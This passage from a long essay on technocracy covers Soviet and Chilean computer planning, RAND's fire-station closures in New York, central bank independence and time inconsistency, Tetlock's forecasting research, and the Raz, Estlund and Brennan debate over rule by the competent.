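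More computing power answers the objection that planners would have too many equations to solve. The standard method for solving n linear equations takes about two-thirds of n³ steps. The BESM-6, the leading Soviet computer of the late 1960s, performed about a million steps a second, so it would have needed about 11 minutes to solve the equations for 1,000 goods and about 21,000 years for a million goods. Today's largest supercomputers perform a billion billion steps a second and could solve the equations for a million goods in less than a second. Planners can also take shortcuts, because making most goods requires only a few others.

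But a faster computer does not supply the numbers in the formulas. If a flood cuts the mines' supply from 10 + p to p − 5, the right price rises to 35, but the computer will keep producing 30 until someone enters the new figure. The mine's manager finds out first, and he may keep quiet if he hopes for a bonus for meeting his target. Sensors and networks can reduce this problem by recording, for example, that a machine is idle, but they cannot record how a manager would cope with a shortage he has never faced, or what people would pay for a product nobody has invented. Lange himself observes that the television industry created the demand for television sets.

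He also says that long-term planners must begin with an objective function, a formula for what the plan should maximise, such as the growth of national income. A computer can find the plan that scores highest on the formula, but somebody has to decide that income growth matters more than, say, shorter working hours.

Even if Hayek is right, markets can still go wrong, because prices leave out the smoke from the tin smelter and the needs of people who have no money. His argument is strongest against running a whole economy in detail, because an official who decides how high to build a sea wall needs much less of this scattered knowledge than one who sets the price of every screw.

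### OGAS and the ministries

Soviet planners had good reason to want Lange's computer. New East Digital Archive reports that by 1960 three million officials were trying to keep track of the economy, and that one forecast predicted that within twenty years, meeting growth targets would take as many officials as the country had workers. In January 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialised in military computing, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing to link the country's main computers. Kitov later suggested a network that would serve the armed forces in wartime and use its spare capacity for economic problems in peacetime. The historian Gerovitch writes in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the armed forces did not want to share their facilities with civilians.

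Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962. His All-State Automated System (OGAS, from its Russian initials) was to have a main computing centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres, and as many as 20,000 local terminals. Factories would report output and stocks as they changed, and the computers would revise the plan. The idea alarmed Washington, where Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an assistant to President Kennedy, warned in October 1962 that computers might give Soviet industry a tremendous advantage by 1970 (Gerovitch, 2015, *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*).

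Soviet equipment lagged far behind the plan. A census in January 1970 found 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union and 62,500 in the United States, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), and Soviet factories built only about 350 BESM-6 computers in twenty years.

The ministries were a bigger obstacle. Each had its own factories, figures and reserves, and OGAS would have exposed them all to whoever ran the network. The finance ministry and the Central Statistical Administration also competed to run it. When Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo on 1 October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for something more modest, praising computers that controlled the lights and music in hen houses to increase egg production. The Politburo refused to fund the full network and let ministries and factories build separate systems instead.

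Gerovitch says each ministry then built a system incompatible with the others and used it to protect its power. The number of documents circulating through the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron. Lower-level officials also distorted their reports to make things look better.

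Nobody ran OGAS, so we can't tell from its history whether Lange was right about the calculations. Its history does show that unreliable institutions may block their own replacement, as well as lack the competence to choose a good one. The false reports would have remained a problem even if the network had been completed, because it would have sent them to Moscow faster without correcting them.

### Chile's alarm system

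Chile built much of a smaller system. By the end of 1971, the elected socialist government of Salvador Allende controlled more than 150 businesses and had few people who knew how to manage them. In July 1971, Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. They started Project Cybersyn, which combined a network of telex machines (typewriters that exchange messages over telephone-style lines), a statistical program, an economic simulator, and a futuristic operations room with seven armchairs.

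Cybersyn's main program was an alarm system. Each factory was to send around ten figures a day, such as output, stocks of raw materials and the number of absent workers. The program compared each figure with what the factory could achieve using its existing resources, so a mill that spun 80 tonnes of yarn out of a possible 100 scored 0.8. It then classified each change as ordinary variation, a one-day blip, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. A mill that usually scored between 0.78 and 0.82 would set off an alarm after three days at about 0.7, but not with a score of 0.79. Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* treats the project as Lange's idea put into practice, but Cybersyn did not calculate prices for the whole economy.

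The alarm went first to the factory's own managers, who had a set time to fix the problem. If they failed, it went to the next level up, and so on towards the top of government. This partly answered Hayek, because the managers acted first and the centre heard only about problems that lower levels had not fixed. It did little to answer Wiener, because a later government could have kept the same equipment, cut the managers' time to zero, and watched every factory from Santiago.

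The network had its main test in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government, joined by many shopkeepers and professionals. Officials set up a command centre and used the telex machines around the clock to find out which roads were open, where goods were running short and which trucks were available. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. Participants later said that this had helped the government survive, but nobody can tell how many deliveries would have failed without it. The strike ended in early November, after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet. The telex network, the oldest technology in Cybersyn, was the useful part of the project during the strike, and people made the decisions rather than the statistical program.

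The statistical program often worked too slowly. The historian Eden Medina describes a cement-factory manager who noticed that he was about to run out of coal and travelled to the mine to fix the problem, several days before Cybersyn warned him of a possible shortage. By May 1973 the project covered, at least in part, about a quarter of the nationalised firms, which brought in about half of the sector's revenue. The operations room was still a prototype when the military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project.

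### Closing fire stations by formula

In New York, computer models influenced decisions that affected hundreds of thousands of people. In 1968 Mayor John Lindsay hired the RAND Corporation, a research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, to study the city's services. The number of fire alarms had been rising steeply for years, and the city was running short of money. RAND's researchers tried to work out where fire companies, each a crew with its engine or ladder truck, would be most useful.

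The researchers mainly measured how quickly a fire company could reach a fire. They would have preferred to measure deaths and damage, but nobody had good data on how these depended on where companies were stationed. Two of the researchers, Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum, found a simple rule for the average distance to the nearest free company. On a grid of streets, it is about 0.63 × √(A/N) miles, where A is the area in square miles and N is the number of free companies.

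Suppose that a busy district has 16 fire companies in 4 square miles and a quiet one has 4 in 16 square miles. When every company is at its station, the average distance to a fire is 0.32 miles in the busy district and 1.26 miles in the quiet one. At 20 miles an hour, closing one company adds about 2 seconds to the average journey in the busy district and 35 seconds in the quiet one. On these figures, the busy district seems the better place to close a company.

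But companies in busy districts are often out fighting fires. If 10 of the 16 are out, closing one adds 9 seconds. If 14 are out, it adds 66 seconds, nearly twice the increase from a closure in the quiet district. Kolesar and Blum's formula can allow for this, because N counts only free companies, but using an average value of N still understates the effect of a closure on the busiest nights. The journalist Joe Flood reports in *The Fires* (2010) that the model used to choose stations assumed that every company was always at its station. He also says the researchers concluded from limited stopwatch timings that traffic made little difference to how fast fire engines travelled.

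In 1972 New York's fire department closed six companies and moved seven others, and the city closed more during its financial crisis a few years later. Several of the companies had served poor, crowded parts of the Bronx and Brooklyn. During the 1970s fire and abandonment destroyed most of the housing in some neighbourhoods of the South Bronx. The public-health researchers Deborah and Rodrick Wallace blame the closures for much of this destruction. Their case is plausible, since a fire that burns longer can spread to the next building and tie up more crews. But fires were increasing before 1972, and landlords were already abandoning or burning buildings that no longer made money, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the closures caused.

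### Goals for citizens, means for experts

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had been criticising this style of government since the early 1960s. In essays such as "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), he distinguished technical questions, about how to achieve a given aim, from practical questions, about how people want to live together. He argued that when a government describes its work as keeping the economy stable and fixing malfunctions, every question looks technical and citizens seem to have nothing to debate. In his view, choices that favour some groups over others then escape challenge because they look like solutions to engineering problems.

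A technocrat can reply that citizens should set the goals and experts should choose the means, as a ship's passengers choose the destination and its pilot chooses the route. Lange's planners likewise choose what to maximise before the computer starts. This division works well when people can state a goal completely in advance and the available means differ only in how well they achieve it, as when firefighters set the water pressure in a hose.

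Closing fire stations is a harder case. Even if New Yorkers set the goal of protecting people from fire at a lower cost, the experts still have to choose how to measure it. One option is to minimize the total delay across all calls. If the busy district has 20 calls for every call in the quiet one, then with 10 companies out, closing a company in the busy district adds 180 seconds of delay for every 35 seconds added by closing one in the quiet district. By that measure, the city should close a company in the quiet district. Another option is to make average distances as equal as possible. These are 0.51 miles in the busy district and 1.26 miles in the quiet one, so by that measure the city should close a company in the busy district. By picking a measure, the experts decide which residents will wait longer.

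The technocrat could let citizens vote on the measure too, which would help by bringing the choice into the open. But people may not know what they think of a measure until they see what it does. Someone who likes the sound of equal distances may change her mind on learning that the district with the most fires will lose a station. Habermas therefore wanted experts and the public to keep discussing goals and means and revising them together. This takes time, so it suits a decision about closing stations better than one about which engine to send tonight. It would also suit the design of automated welfare decisions, which requires weighing missed fraud against false accusations.

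Some of this bargaining did happen in New York, but in private. Flood reports that when the models picked a fire station to close in a politically influential neighbourhood, officials looked for another. Residents of poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to get a second calculation, and the city could tell them the choice was scientific.

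## Decisions given to independent experts, 1977 to 2008

New York's officials could ignore the fire models when closing a station might lose them votes. Starting in 1989, dozens of governments gave up this kind of freedom over interest rates by handing the decision to central banks whose heads they could not easily dismiss. They did so partly because economists had argued that even a competent and honest government would misuse the power. This delegation has a longer statistical record than any other of its kind.

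### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that knows how its actions affect the economy, unlike Plato's ignorant sailors, and wants what its citizens want, unlike Veblen's factory owners, who profit from waste. The government still gets a worse result than it could, because people act now on what they expect it to do later.

One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will never pay for levees there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government will pay after all. People foresee this and build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan in advance stops being the best plan once people have acted on it. Patents raise the same problem, since after an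 invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) gives the example of a tax on savings. Once people have saved, the tax can no longer discourage saving, so the government takes everything. People who expect this save nothing, and the government has to tax wages more heavily instead.

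Kydland and Prescott applied the idea to inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1983) developed it in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* to explain why inflation had been so high. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people, and output rises. In the model, each point of surprise inflation raises output by *a* per cent. The government dislikes inflation, but it wants output to be *k* per cent above normal because taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment lower than it should be. If π is inflation and *y* is the percentage by which output exceeds normal, the government's loss is π² + λ(*y* − *k*)², where λ is the weight it gives to output.

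If the government takes expected inflation as fixed, its best choice is π = λa(k − y). But people can work this out too, so they expect exactly the inflation the government will choose. There is then no surprise, and y is zero. The country ends up with inflation of λak and no extra output.

Suppose a is 1, k is 4 and λ is 0.5. If people expect no inflation, the government can cut its loss from 8 to 5.3 by choosing inflation of 1.3 per cent, which raises output by the same amount. If people foresee this and expect 1.3 per cent, the government will choose 1.8 per cent. Expected and actual inflation match only at 2 per cent, where output is back to normal and the loss is 12. If the government chose zero inflation while people still expected 2 per cent, output would fall 2 per cent below normal and the loss would rise to 18.

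More knowledge would not solve this problem. Kydland and Prescott conclude that control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer a system towards a target, cannot be used for economic planning when people form rational expectations about policy. Even with perfect data, Dubarle's governing machine would also produce 2 per cent inflation if it had the same goals and could revise its plan every year. To avoid this, it would need a way to bind itself to its original plan.

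A law could fix inflation at zero, but it would stop the government from softening a recession after, say, a jump in oil prices. Concern for reputation can also restrain inflation. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) shows that a government that will face the same public again may hold back for fear of losing its trust. The less the government cares about the future, the closer inflation comes to the level it would reach without this restraint, so reputation may have little effect on a minister with an election in six months.

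### A delegate who cares less about output

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker's λ is 0.1, inflation is 0.4 per cent and output is normal. The public's loss, using its λ of 0.5, falls from 12 to about 8.2. In the simple test of delegation, any bias in the delegate made the principal worse off, but here the public delegates because the banker's bias makes it better off.

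Giving the decision to a strict delegate has a drawback when something unexpected happens. Suppose a rise in oil prices would cut output by 3 per cent. The government would let inflation rise from 2 to 3 per cent, so output would fall by only 2 per cent. The delegate would let inflation rise only from 0.4 to about 0.7 per cent, so output would fall by 2.7 per cent. If such shocks have a standard deviation of 2, the public's average loss is 13.3 when the government decides and 9.8 when the delegate does. The loss is 10 with a delegate who ignores output completely, so a delegate can be too strict. If the standard deviation is above about 6.6, the public is better off leaving the decision with the government.

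Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, said he had never seen his colleagues tempted to create surprise inflation. He thought a central bank could aim for normal output. In the example, a delegate who shares the public's λ of 0.5 but sets k at zero produces no inflation on average and still responds fully to shocks. The public's average loss is then 9.3, lower than with Rogoff's delegate. On this view, a central banker with a more modest goal doesn't need an unusual dislike of inflation.

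Another economist, Bennett McCallum, objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem. A government tempted to create inflation will also be tempted to replace a central banker who refuses to. Independence can work only if replacing the central banker, or changing the law, is harder than changing an interest rate.

### Whether independence lowers inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), the best-known early test, compared sixteen mostly rich countries. Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks were the most independent, had average inflation of about 3 per cent a year between 1955 and 1988. In New Zealand and Spain, where politicians had the most control, it was about 8 per cent. Alesina and Summers found little sign that independence affected the level or variability of growth or unemployment. Lower inflation with no apparent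 loss of growth or jobs fits the basic theory, although Rogoff's model also implies less stable output.

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries and counted how often each bank changed its governor. In rich countries, more legal independence was associated with lower inflation. In developing countries it was not, and the turnover of governors was a better guide to inflation, since a law protecting the governor has little effect if the president replaces her every year anyway.

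In a paper that the European Central Bank published in 2025, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque used data on 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 to study what happened after countries changed their central bank laws. They found that reforms made central banks more credible, which they measured by how close inflation came to the official target. They also found that reforms had their full effect on monetary discipline after ten years and worked best in democracies. An average reform raised credibility by 6 per cent after ten years, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026). This is a modest gain, and the European Central Bank has an obvious interest in the subject. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) report in *Long run inflation* that independence reduces inflation much more in the long run than in the short run, and more in developing countries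 than in rich ones. Most earlier researchers had found the opposite about developing countries, perhaps partly because they did not follow these countries for long enough.

The main objection is that public preferences may cause both independence and low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, which wiped out their savings, and might have punished any government that let prices rise rapidly, whoever set interest rates. Such a public would also favour an independent central bank. *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, similarly suggests that independence may be only the proximate cause of low inflation. American experience gives this doubt some support, since inflation fell from 13.5 per cent in 1980 to 3.2 per cent in 1983 under a central bank whose legal independence had hardly changed.

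But preferences usually change slowly, and some reforms have had quick effects. When the British government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, bond prices implied that investors' forecasts of long-run inflation fell by roughly half a percentage point within weeks. In Turkey, President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and pressed for lower interest rates, and in 2022 inflation passed 80 per cent. Energy prices were pushing up inflation almost everywhere that year, but few countries came close to that figure. Independence therefore probably reduces inflation, although by less than the early comparisons suggested.

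How much central bank independence helps depends on the rest of the government. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work*, found that reforms cut inflation only in countries with moderate constraints on politicians. Rulers under weak constraints can ignore the new law, while strong constraints leave less abuse to correct. The paper also describes a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose control of monetary policy may pursue the same ends through public spending, which can make spending decisions worse.

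### Conditions for unelected power

The British arrangement of 1997 shows what made this delegation workable. The finance minister set the Bank a narrow goal, initially inflation of 2.5 per cent. Anyone could check the result in the monthly statistics, and if inflation missed the target by more than one percentage point, the governor had to explain why in an open letter. The government could take back control of interest rates in an emergency, with Parliament's approval, and Parliament could repeal the whole arrangement. Politicians still chose the goal and delegated only the choice of means. Habermas doubted this division of labour, but it is easier with interest rates than with fire stations because one published number measures most of what the public asked for.

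Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, drew general conditions from this experience in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argues that an independent agency should be given a power only if the legislature can state the goal clearly, the public's preferences about that goal are settled, and elected politicians could not credibly commit themselves to it. The agency's tools must also reasonably be expected to work, and there must be outside experts who can criticise its decisions. The agency should not make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses. Tucker wants decisions made by a committee that publishes its votes and reasons, rather than by a single powerful governor, and rules set in advance for what the agency may do in a crisis.

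Central banks don't fully meet the condition about gains and losses. Higher interest rates help savers at the expense of borrowers, and some groups are more likely than others to lose their jobs in a recession. After the financial crisis of 2008, central banks also bought huge quantities of bonds, which raised the price of assets that mostly belong to richer people. A defender can reply that legislatures can compensate the losers through taxes and benefits, and that high inflation redistributes wealth too. This is a good argument for letting central banks set interest rates, but a weaker one for letting them decide which companies' bonds to buy.

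Tucker's conditions rule out delegating much of what governments do. In 1997 Blinder suggested that Congress might set the broad aims of tax policy and let an independent body work out the details. He thought tax policy resembled monetary policy because both are technical and benefit from patience. But tax policy consists largely of deciding who pays, and Congress would have to write most of the tax code itself to settle that in enough detail to meet Tucker's conditions.

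How to make a mandate revocable is also in dispute. Congress can pass a law to change the Federal Reserve's goals or abolish it, but a president may dismiss its governors only "for cause". President Trump has been trying to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook since August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. She says he really wants lower interest rates, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay while the case continues. The same day it ruled six to three that the law could not protect Federal Trade Commission commissioners from dismissal by the president. *The Supreme Court Opinions in Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook*, from the legal podcast Consumer Finance Monitor, notes that the Court suggested the Federal Reserve might have a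 special constitutional status. The Court did not decide what counts as cause. The White House then set up a committee to consider Cook's dismissal and scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Her lawyers said in November that she would not attend.

If Congress passed a law to take back control of interest rates, voters would know whom to blame for the results. But a president who can dismiss individual governors over old paperwork could get lower rates without Congress, and investors who expected this would also expect higher inflation.

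### Tetlock's experts

The case for an independent central bank requires central bankers to have a different aim from ministers and keep to it, but not to know more than ministers do. In 2021 many central bankers thought rising inflation would soon fade, but in June 2022 it reached 9.1 per cent in the United States. Anyone who wants to give experts power because they know more therefore needs other evidence.

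The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from experts, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, more than half of whom had doctorates, and they made 82,361 forecasts. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth staying in its recent range, rising above it or falling below it, and the experts gave each outcome a probability. Tetlock also asked them about countries outside their speciality.

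He scored the answers partly by the squared gap between the probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. This method penalises overconfidence heavily. If certain events happen 70 per cent of the time, someone who gives each of them a probability of 70 per cent has an average score of 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. An expert who correctly sees that the events are likely, but says 90 per cent, also scores 0.25, so her overconfidence leaves her no better than the person who knows nothing.

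Events that Tetlock's experts called impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time. On average, their forecasts were little better, if at all, than giving every outcome the same probability. They were worse than simple rules, such as assuming that each outcome would be as common as in the past or that the latest trend would continue, and much worse than formal statistical models. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-informed outsiders. Both groups beat Berkeley undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, so some knowledge helped, but the benefit stopped at about the level of an attentive newspaper reader.

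Whether an expert was on the left or the right made little difference to accuracy, but style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling people who explain most things with one big idea hedgehogs, and people who combine many smaller ideas and often change their minds foxes. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs but less accurate than the statistical models. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality, where they knew enough to explain away whatever didn't fit. Experts whom journalists often consulted were less accurate than obscure ones. Howard Scott, who promoted energy certificates, seems to have been a hedgehog, and he was popular with newspapers for a few months.

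These results weaken the superiority premise but don't refute it. Tetlock chose questions with uncertain answers, and perhaps nobody can predict a coup three years ahead. He did not test ministers or ordinary voters against the experts, so we can't conclude from his study who should govern. Forecasting is also only part of expertise. For example, a doctor may not be able to predict which of her patients will die this year but still know which drug will save more of them.

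### Forecasting tournaments

Tetlock's next project was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to forecast world events. A typical question was whether a country would leave the euro by a given date, and the deadlines were clear and usually less than a year away. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. It beat the other university teams so clearly that IARPA stopped funding those teams after two years.

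After each year the project named roughly the best 2 per cent of its volunteers superforecasters. If they had only been lucky, most should have fallen back towards the average the next year. As a group they did not, and they pulled further ahead once they worked in teams. Many had no professional background in foreign affairs, and one was a retired computer programmer. They tended to draw on many ideas rather than one big theory, to start by asking how often similar things had happened before, and to revise their forecasts often and in small steps. Less than an hour of training in these habits made ordinary volunteers about 10 per cent more accurate.

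The researchers improved on individual forecasts by averaging them and then moving the average away from 50 per cent. Suppose two people each give an event a 50 per cent chance, and then separate clues move each of them to 70 per cent. Their average is 70, but someone with both clues should multiply the odds of 7 to 3 by themselves, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. The gain comes from combining what different people know, as in Aristotle's comparison with a feast to which many contribute. But if both people had read the same newspaper story, the answer would still be 70.

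Superforecasters are often said to have been about 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. This claim is less certain than the other results, because the organisers combined the two groups' forecasts by different methods. There is better evidence that superforecasters were more accurate than other volunteers, because all the volunteers answered the same questions under the same rules.

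So some people judge better than others, as the superiority premise requires, at least on short-range questions with clear answers. Credentials and fame are poor ways to find them, and a scored record is much better. With such a record, Plato's crew could have recognised a good pilot without learning navigation. Researchers later used the same scoring to compare AI systems with people.

A government needs to know what would happen under each policy it might choose, but it can adopt only one. If a forecaster says that unemployment will be 5 per cent with a tax cut and 7 per cent without it, and Parliament passes the tax cut, nobody can check the second forecast. Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without a policy by trying it in some towns and not in others. They can't do that with a war or a new constitution, and a forecaster who is excellent at predicting next month's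 election has no comparable record on either.

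## The philosophical dispute over rule by the competent, 1986 to 2016

Tetlock's superforecasters judged short-range questions better than other people did, but nobody thinks this entitled them to give orders. To argue from better judgement to a right to rule, a technocrat needs the authority premise, that whoever decides better ought to decide. Philosophers have argued about versions of this premise since Plato, and the modern dispute begins with an account of authority that was not written about technocrats.

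### Obeying for one's own reasons

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that a person has authority over others when they are more likely to do what they already have reason to do by following his instructions than by deciding for themselves. A woman with an infection, for example, has good reason to take whichever drug will cure her. Her doctor's instructions have authority over her if she is more likely to take the right drug by following them than by choosing for herself. Raz calls this test the normal justification thesis. He calls the whole account the service conception, because it treats authorities as servants of the people they direct and holds that their orders should rest on reasons those people already have. A governor who knows a great deal about farming still fails the test if he makes farmers plant a crop that enriches his brother.

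Raz holds that an order differs from advice because it replaces the listener's own judgement instead of adding to it. Suppose a doctor picks the better of two drugs 80 per cent of the time and his patient would pick it 60 per cent of the time. If she always follows him, she is right 80 per cent of the time, but if she follows him only when she agrees, she is relying on her own judgement and is right 60 per cent of the time. Raz leaves room for ignoring clear mistakes, which people can recognise without expertise, such as a fraction given as the sum of a column of whole numbers.

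This gives experts a stronger claim to authority than Bakunin allowed them, since he consulted the bootmaker but kept the decision for himself. It also covers cases where nobody knows more than anyone else. Drivers all have reason to keep to the same side of the road, and a government that picks a side helps them do so, even though it knows no more about driving than they do.

But under Raz's test, an authority is legitimate only for particular people and on particular matters. A law on the safety of medicines may bind most people but not a pharmacologist who knows better, while a speed limit binds her as much as anyone. An agency that passes the test on interest rates gains no authority over schools. Raz also excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, so even a matchmaker with an excellent record has no right to assign husbands.

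He adds that people must be able to form a reliable belief that the authority passes the test, so a perfect ruler whom nobody could recognise would bind nobody. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises this last condition. It is certainly hard to meet in politics. To know that a ministry chooses better than I would, I need some way of telling which choices were right, and if I had that I might not need the ministry. (The article Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, published in 2006 modified parts of the account in answer to critics, many of whom had found it too thin.)

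Hershovitz (2003) objects in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's normal justification thesis does not capture when a democratic government is legitimate. Suppose an economist understands taxation better than parliament does. Under Raz's thesis, a badly designed tax may have no authority over her, yet most people would say she owes it because parliament passed it fairly and she had a vote like everyone else. Raz can answer that she has other reasons to pay, such as not undermining a useful institution. Those reasons may be enough in her case, but they don't explain why having a vote seemed to matter.

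### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) contains the best-known case against epistocracy by a philosopher who accepts much of the argument for it. Estlund divides that argument into tenets about truth, knowledge and authority. He accepts that some political questions have correct answers and that some citizens know more of them than others. He rejects the authority tenet, that this knowledge justifies giving those citizens power over the rest. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and says the tenet rests on an "expert/boss fallacy".

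A nutritionist who knows exactly what her neighbour should eat still may not force him to eat it. Raz could say that diet is something people should decide for themselves. Estlund makes the more general point that knowledge alone does not give anyone authority over others. Patients usually agree to treatment, but most citizens have never agreed to their government, so its authority needs a basis other than consent.

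Estlund's own condition is that nobody has authority over other people without a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. He does not define "qualified" exactly, but he means to exclude unreasonable views. Qualified people might all agree that some citizens are wiser than others, but they would not agree on which ones. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought voters ought to defer to economists, Estlund argued that some citizens could reasonably doubt the benefits of giving more power to graduates or economists. His argument required only that these doubts be reasonable, not that they be correct.

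His other objection is that educated people may share a hidden bias. In 1861 John Stuart Mill had proposed giving them extra votes. Estlund grants that education may improve political judgement, but a shared prejudice or blind spot may do more harm than the education does good. Using the squared losses from the simple test of delegation, suppose the whole public's decisions have no bias and a variance of 9 around the right policy, for an average loss of 9. Educated people's decisions have a variance of only 4 but a shared bias of 3, so their average loss is 4 + 3² = 13. If the bias were known to come from, say, having too few poor people among the graduates, the state could give poor graduates more votes. Estlund replies that there may be biases nobody has yet identified, and no reweighting can correct those.

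Estlund presents this bias only as a possibility, which is all his argument needs. But if a merely possible bias is enough to block a proposal, it is hard to see how any proposal could pass, including universal suffrage. Estlund defends democracy on the grounds that it does better than chance at avoiding disasters such as war and famine, without singling out anyone as wiser than anyone else. He compares it to a jury, whose verdict binds even when mistaken because the procedure is a decent one. He thinks fairness alone could not explain why the verdict binds, since tossing a coin is also fair.

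### Brennan's incompetent jury

The philosopher Jason Brennan drew the opposite conclusion from the jury comparison. His paper *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), a forerunner of his book *Against Democracy* (2016), describes three juries that each find a defendant guilty. The first paid no attention to the trial, the second believed a bizarre conspiracy theory, and the third convicted him because he was a Muslim. Brennan argues that the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even a correct one, and that telling him the same jurors had done good work in other cases would not help.

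From this Brennan derives the competence principle. He argues that it is unjust to impose serious decisions on people by force if the decision-makers were incompetent or morally unreasonable, or decided in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Because voters hold power over other people as well as themselves, he concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate and that universal suffrage violates this right.

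Brennan says that this avoids Estlund's fallacy, because he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. But somebody still has to govern. If an exam removes 40 per cent of voters, the other 60 per cent will rule them, and a person who failed can put Estlund's question to those who passed. Brennan's principle is a basis for disqualifying voters, but it doesn't justify the authority of the remaining voters over those disqualified.

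Another difficulty is that an exam can test knowledge of economics far more easily than moral character. An electorate of graduates that chose a candidate out of racism would violate the competence principle just as Brennan's third jury does. Civil servants, courts and parliaments also stand between elections and the decisions that governments impose, and Brennan accepts that good policies sometimes follow from bad voting.

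Brennan's most effective reply to Estlund concerns the voting age. Every democracy has one, although some sixteen-year-olds understand politics better than some sixty-year-olds, and reasonable people disagree about where to set it. The voting age therefore fails Estlund's condition too. Brennan calls it a mild injustice and thinks a good exam would be about equally mild. He considers universal suffrage worse, comparing it to enforcing the verdicts of bad juries. An important difference is that everyone starts out below the voting age and nearly everyone reaches it without doing anything. Brennan says that most people could pass an exam if they made the effort, but that effort would be harder for a cleaner with two jobs than for a retired lawyer.

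### What voters don't know

In the year *Against Democracy* appeared, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that 26 per cent of American adults could name all three branches of their government. Economists call a simple explanation for this rational ignorance. If a vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $10,000 to the voter, the expected gain from voting well is about a sixtieth of a cent, too little to justify an evening spent reading about tariffs. A voter who cares about everyone else has more at stake, but she still has little chance of changing the result.

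Ignorance would do less damage if voters' mistakes cancelled out, but Brennan cites evidence that they do not. Caplan compared the economic beliefs of ordinary Americans with those of economists and found that the public had consistent biases, such as underestimating the benefits of foreign trade. The political scientist Scott Althaus used survey data to estimate what Americans would want if they all had full knowledge of politics but were otherwise the same, and found that their preferences would differ systematically from their actual ones. In a similar exercise in 1996, Larry Bartels estimated that sitting presidents had done about five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters.

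Other evidence is weaker. Brennan mentions research by Andrew Healy that found voters punished incumbents for bad weather. Healy and his colleagues also reported that incumbents gained votes when the local college football team won, but Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes argued in 2015 that this result was probably due to chance.

A person who fails a quiz may still vote competently. Brennan himself gives the example of Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever, reasonable sister supports one of them. Copying her sister may be a competent way to vote, and an exam could not easily detect it.

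### Exams, vetoes and a simulated public

Brennan's book considers several ways of giving more weight to knowledge. One is a licence to vote. A review for the Cato Institute suggests that the civics part of the American citizenship test could serve as the exam, and that people who pass might get extra votes rather than being the only ones allowed to vote. Another is an epistocratic council, whose members would have to show their competence. The council could veto laws passed by elected politicians but not make its own. This reverses the usual order in the four steps from advice to rule, since the public makes the decisions and the experts hold the veto.

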